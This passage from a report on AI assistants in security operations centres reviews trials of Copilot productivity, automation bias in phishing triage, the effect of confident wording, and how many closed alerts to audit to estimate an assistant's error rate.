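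Novices estimated that Copilot had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the group without it took only about 5 minutes longer. Some people in that group gave up on difficult questions, which shortened their time. Even so, the gap between the estimated and measured savings is a good reason to be cautious about surveys that ask users how much time an assistant saves.

Microsoft later found similar gains in administrative work. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024), 181 freelancers investigated login and device problems, and those with Copilot were 35% more accurate and took 30% less time. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025), an agent for managing access policies raised accuracy by 48% and cut the time by 43% among 162 administrators. None of these trials measured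 how many attacks the participants missed.

### Faster closure in live operations

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that had adopted Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not, using records of 95,522 incidents from real SOCs between March and August 2024. Three months after adoption, the adopters' time to resolve an incident had fallen by 30% relative to the other group. There was no clear change in the first two months.

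The 30% result only just met the 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049), and four of the five alternative analyses the researchers tabulated did not meet it. The organisations also chose whether to adopt Copilot, so, as the researchers point out, a SOC with a larger budget might buy Copilot and hire more analysts at the same time. The researchers counted only incidents that analysts resolved within 12 hours, which may have left out many of the most serious ones.

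Resolution time also falls when an analyst wrongly closes an incident. If the clinics' analyst had dismissed the alert at two in the morning as maintenance, the SOC's average time would have improved. The study measured only time, so it provides no evidence about missed attacks.

A much smaller test in a university SOC also measured time. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, report that their own assistant cut the time per ticket by about 40%. Two of the researchers, working as entry-level analysts, handled eight real tickets twice each, once with the assistant and once without. The assistant saved 56% of the time when they used it on the second attempt, after they already knew the ticket, but only 4% when they used it on the first. In a fairer comparison of first attempts only, tickets took an average of 10.0 minutes with the assistant and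 15.9 without, a saving of 37%, but the two averages come from different sets of just four tickets.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a wrong suggestion because it comes from a machine, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably.

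Trained staff may be less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence for the bias was much weaker in studies where experts did their real work, which included all four that did not find it.

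In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft phishing triage agent with 167 security analysts. Each analyst sorted 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without the agent, and another saw its verdict and a short explanation for each email. A third received the emails in the agent's order, with suspected attacks first, but did not know an agent was involved.

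The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono added some. For example, he gave some malicious emails a verdict of "not malicious" and an explanation adapted from a similar harmless email. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email wrongly labelled harmless and one harmless email wrongly labelled malicious. The analysts who saw the verdicts knew that about 5% of the harmless verdicts and 20% of the malicious verdicts would be wrong.

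The table shows how often the analysts made the wrong decision, in per cent.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's mistake | Without the agent | With the verdict shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Dismissed an attack | 18 | 12 |
| Malicious, wrong | Flagged a harmless email | 48 | 54 |
| Harmless, correct | Flagged a harmless email | 35 | 14 |
| Harmless, wrong | Dismissed an attack | 17 | 46 |

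The differences in the first two rows could easily be chance, so there is no sign that analysts simply accepted the agent's "malicious" verdicts. But they did defer to its "harmless" verdicts, and when it wrongly called an attack harmless, they missed the attack nearly three times as often as the analysts working alone.

Some of this deference was sensible, since the agent was usually right when it judged an email harmless. Among the 20 emails it judged harmless in each queue, seeing the verdicts prevented about four false alarms (21% of 19) and added 0.29 missed attacks. That is worthwhile only if a missed attack does less harm than about 14 false alarms. Bono's scoring system gave four points for identifying an attack and one for identifying a harmless email, so deferring to the agent raised analysts' scores in the trial. At the clinics, where an attack could expose thousands of patient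 files, deferring would probably do more harm than good.

### Where the time saving came from

Analysts who saw the verdicts took about as long to sort the whole queue as those without the agent. The productivity gain in Bono's paper, up to 6.5 times as many attacks found per minute, assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, that it closes every email it considers harmless, and that people review only the rest. If 20% of emails are malicious, and the agent finds 80% of them and is right in 80% of its malicious verdicts, the gain falls to 3.1 times.

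Bono argues that reviewing the agent's harmless verdicts adds little protection because analysts usually agree with them. But the figures also support a different conclusion, that the agent should not show its verdict to the person checking it. Suppose there are 100 attacks and the agent finds 80. The error rates in the table then give these rough totals:

| Arrangement | Attacks found |
|---|---|
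| Analysts review everything without the agent | 82 |
| The agent closes what it considers harmless, and analysts review the rest | 70 |
| Analysts review everything with the verdicts shown | 81 |
| Analysts see the malicious verdicts, and others review the remaining emails without a verdict | 87 |

The last arrangement finds the most attacks but loses most of the time savings. It also works only if the second group of reviewers cannot tell that the agent classified the emails they review as harmless, for example because their queue also includes other emails.

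At this level of accuracy, Bono estimates that analysts alone find 79% of attacks and that the second arrangement finds 70%. After adjustment for the analysts' experience, the gap was 4 percentage points and not statistically significant. Bono concludes from this that the productivity gain does not reduce protection. That conclusion is too strong, because the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful loss, and Bono's example of an acceptable difference in recall was 3 points.

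### Confident wording and explanations

The way an assistant words its answer also affects whether people accept it. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested people who were not security analysts, 34 on phishing emails and 24 on network intrusions. The intrusion group found 75% of intrusions with a language model's help, up from 59% without it. This is direct evidence of fewer missed attacks, but each person judged only two samples alone and two with help. Everyone also worked alone first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

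Across both tasks, the model led participants to correct a wrong answer 28 times and to abandon a right one 8 times. They ignored its correct advice 14 times. In the phishing task, a definite answer such as "This is a phishing email" made the odds that they would follow the advice almost five times as high. Confident wording therefore helps only when the model is right, and otherwise does harm. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a study of cybersecurity students, who did better on routine tasks but sometimes relied on wrong suggestions in harder ones, with harmful results.

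Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared ways of explaining the same kind of recommendation. The 24 participants, half of them security analysts, sorted simulated alerts. They were right 65% of the time when they saw only a confidence bar, 71% with a short written rationale and 82% with a confidence bar and a rationale they could open. When the explanation described what would have changed the recommendation, they were right 78% of the time, but it took the most effort. Novices tended to trust the written rationales too much.

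Each participant saw only four alerts in each format, and Rajhans had no group without explanations, so the results rank the formats but cannot show that any of them is better than no explanation. Bono's analysts also had access to an explanation and still missed attacks. Singh and colleagues recommend showing log excerpts and command traces instead, without a label, but did not test whether this reduces errors. At the clinics, the assistant could link to the maintenance calendar and the process log so that the analyst can check them herself.

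They also cite research in which delaying the AI's answer made people rely on it less, at the risk that they would ignore good advice. A SOC could try this by having analysts record their own view before they see the verdict. The experiment with 2,784 people also suggests making a verdict as easy to reject as to accept. If closing an alert takes one click and escalating it requires a long form, tired analysts have a reason to accept a verdict that the alert is harmless.

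### Adoption and trust

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations assessed five risks of using language models, and over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews. One manager said people might find that the model works, skip one review because it is easier, and then keep skipping them. A few practitioners admitted that they did not always check the model's output. Several of the contributing factors they named, such as time pressure and fatigue, are also reasons for buying an assistant.

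Some practitioners believed only experts could reliably spot the model's errors, while others thought the model was most useful to junior staff. The first Copilot trials fit both views, since novices improved most in accuracy but had the least knowledge for checking the answers.

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, 2026) worked in a SOC for more than a year and found that analysts became more comfortable trusting an assistant as they adapted its behaviour to their needs. That trust is justified only if the changes also made the assistant more accurate.

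Recent surveys describe widespread AI use and many uninvestigated alerts, but companies that sell AI for SOCs commissioned them. *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (Davison, 2026) reports on a survey of 250 IT and security professionals for the vendor Prophet Security. Of the respondents, 40% already used AI in daily SOC work and 56% were evaluating or testing it. Organisations left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated, and 60% of respondents said such an alert had later become a serious incident. The published figures include no earlier year for comparison, so they do not establish the headline's claim that more alerts are ignored as AI use grows.

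Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a November survey by another vendor, Dropzone AI. The survey put the share of alerts that nobody investigates or validates at 55%, almost twice Prophet's figure, and found that 39% of respondents used AI in full production. Kelly writes that trust is still lacking and that many teams find it hard to strike a balance in how they use the technology.

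Among Prophet's respondents who already used AI, 72% reported that it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. These are users' own estimates, and such estimates were far too high in Microsoft's novice trial. The figures on unread alerts are also uncertain, but they give a baseline for judging the attacks an assistant misses. If a SOC ignores a random 28% of its alerts, it never looks at about 28% of the attacks that triggered alerts. An assistant that misses some attacks could still improve on that if it reads alerts nobody else would, but it may do harm if it replaces careful review by analysts.

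### Auditing closed alerts

When an assistant closes alerts by itself, a SOC can estimate how often it is wrong by having people investigate a random sample. Suppose 1% of the closed alerts were real attacks. The chance that a sample of n contains none of them is 0.99ⁿ, so a 95% chance of including at least one requires

1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95

This gives n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99, or 299 alerts. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the error rate.

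The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every error, but analysts in Bono's trial did not. Working without the agent, they caught 83% of the attacks it had wrongly called harmless, compared with only 54% when they saw its verdict. The table applies these rates to the audit and gives the number of alerts needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one error.

| Share of closed alerts that are attacks | Perfect reviewer | Verdict hidden (83%) | Verdict shown (54%) |
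|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 71 | 110 |
| 1% | 299 | 360 | 554 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,608 | 5,547 |

Hiding the verdict from the reviewer cuts the sample an audit needs by about a third. Under the "four-eyes" rule that some practitioners favour, two people must approve a decision, and the second is likewise a much better check if she reaches her own conclusion before seeing the first person's. Auditors should also mix in some escalated alerts or past attacks, or the reviewer will soon learn that almost everything in the audit is harmless.

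Auditing 299 alerts would take about 65 hours at 13 minutes per alert, the average manual time in the university SOC, or about 374 hours at 75 minutes, the average investigation time in Prophet's survey. A small SOC could spread the audit over several months, as long as it starts again when the model or its instructions change.

If a perfect reviewer finds no errors among 299 alerts, the SOC can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Even a rate that low may be too high. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts, 0.8% of the closed alerts were attacks, but these made up 35% of all the attacks. The SOC should therefore also run known attacks through the assistant and count how many it closes, which measures recall directly. The SOC could also add a separate, larger sample of alerts from its most sensitive systems, such as the clinics' patient portal, where even a rare mistake would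 be serious.

Planted errors can also test the analysts. In an interview with Help Net Security, Bar Lanyado of the security company Lasso recommends exercises with deliberately misleading model output. Bono's trial used the same idea to measure reliance. A SOC could run such a test on a training system by attaching a false verdict of "harmless" to a few past attacks and comparing how often analysts miss them with and without the verdict.
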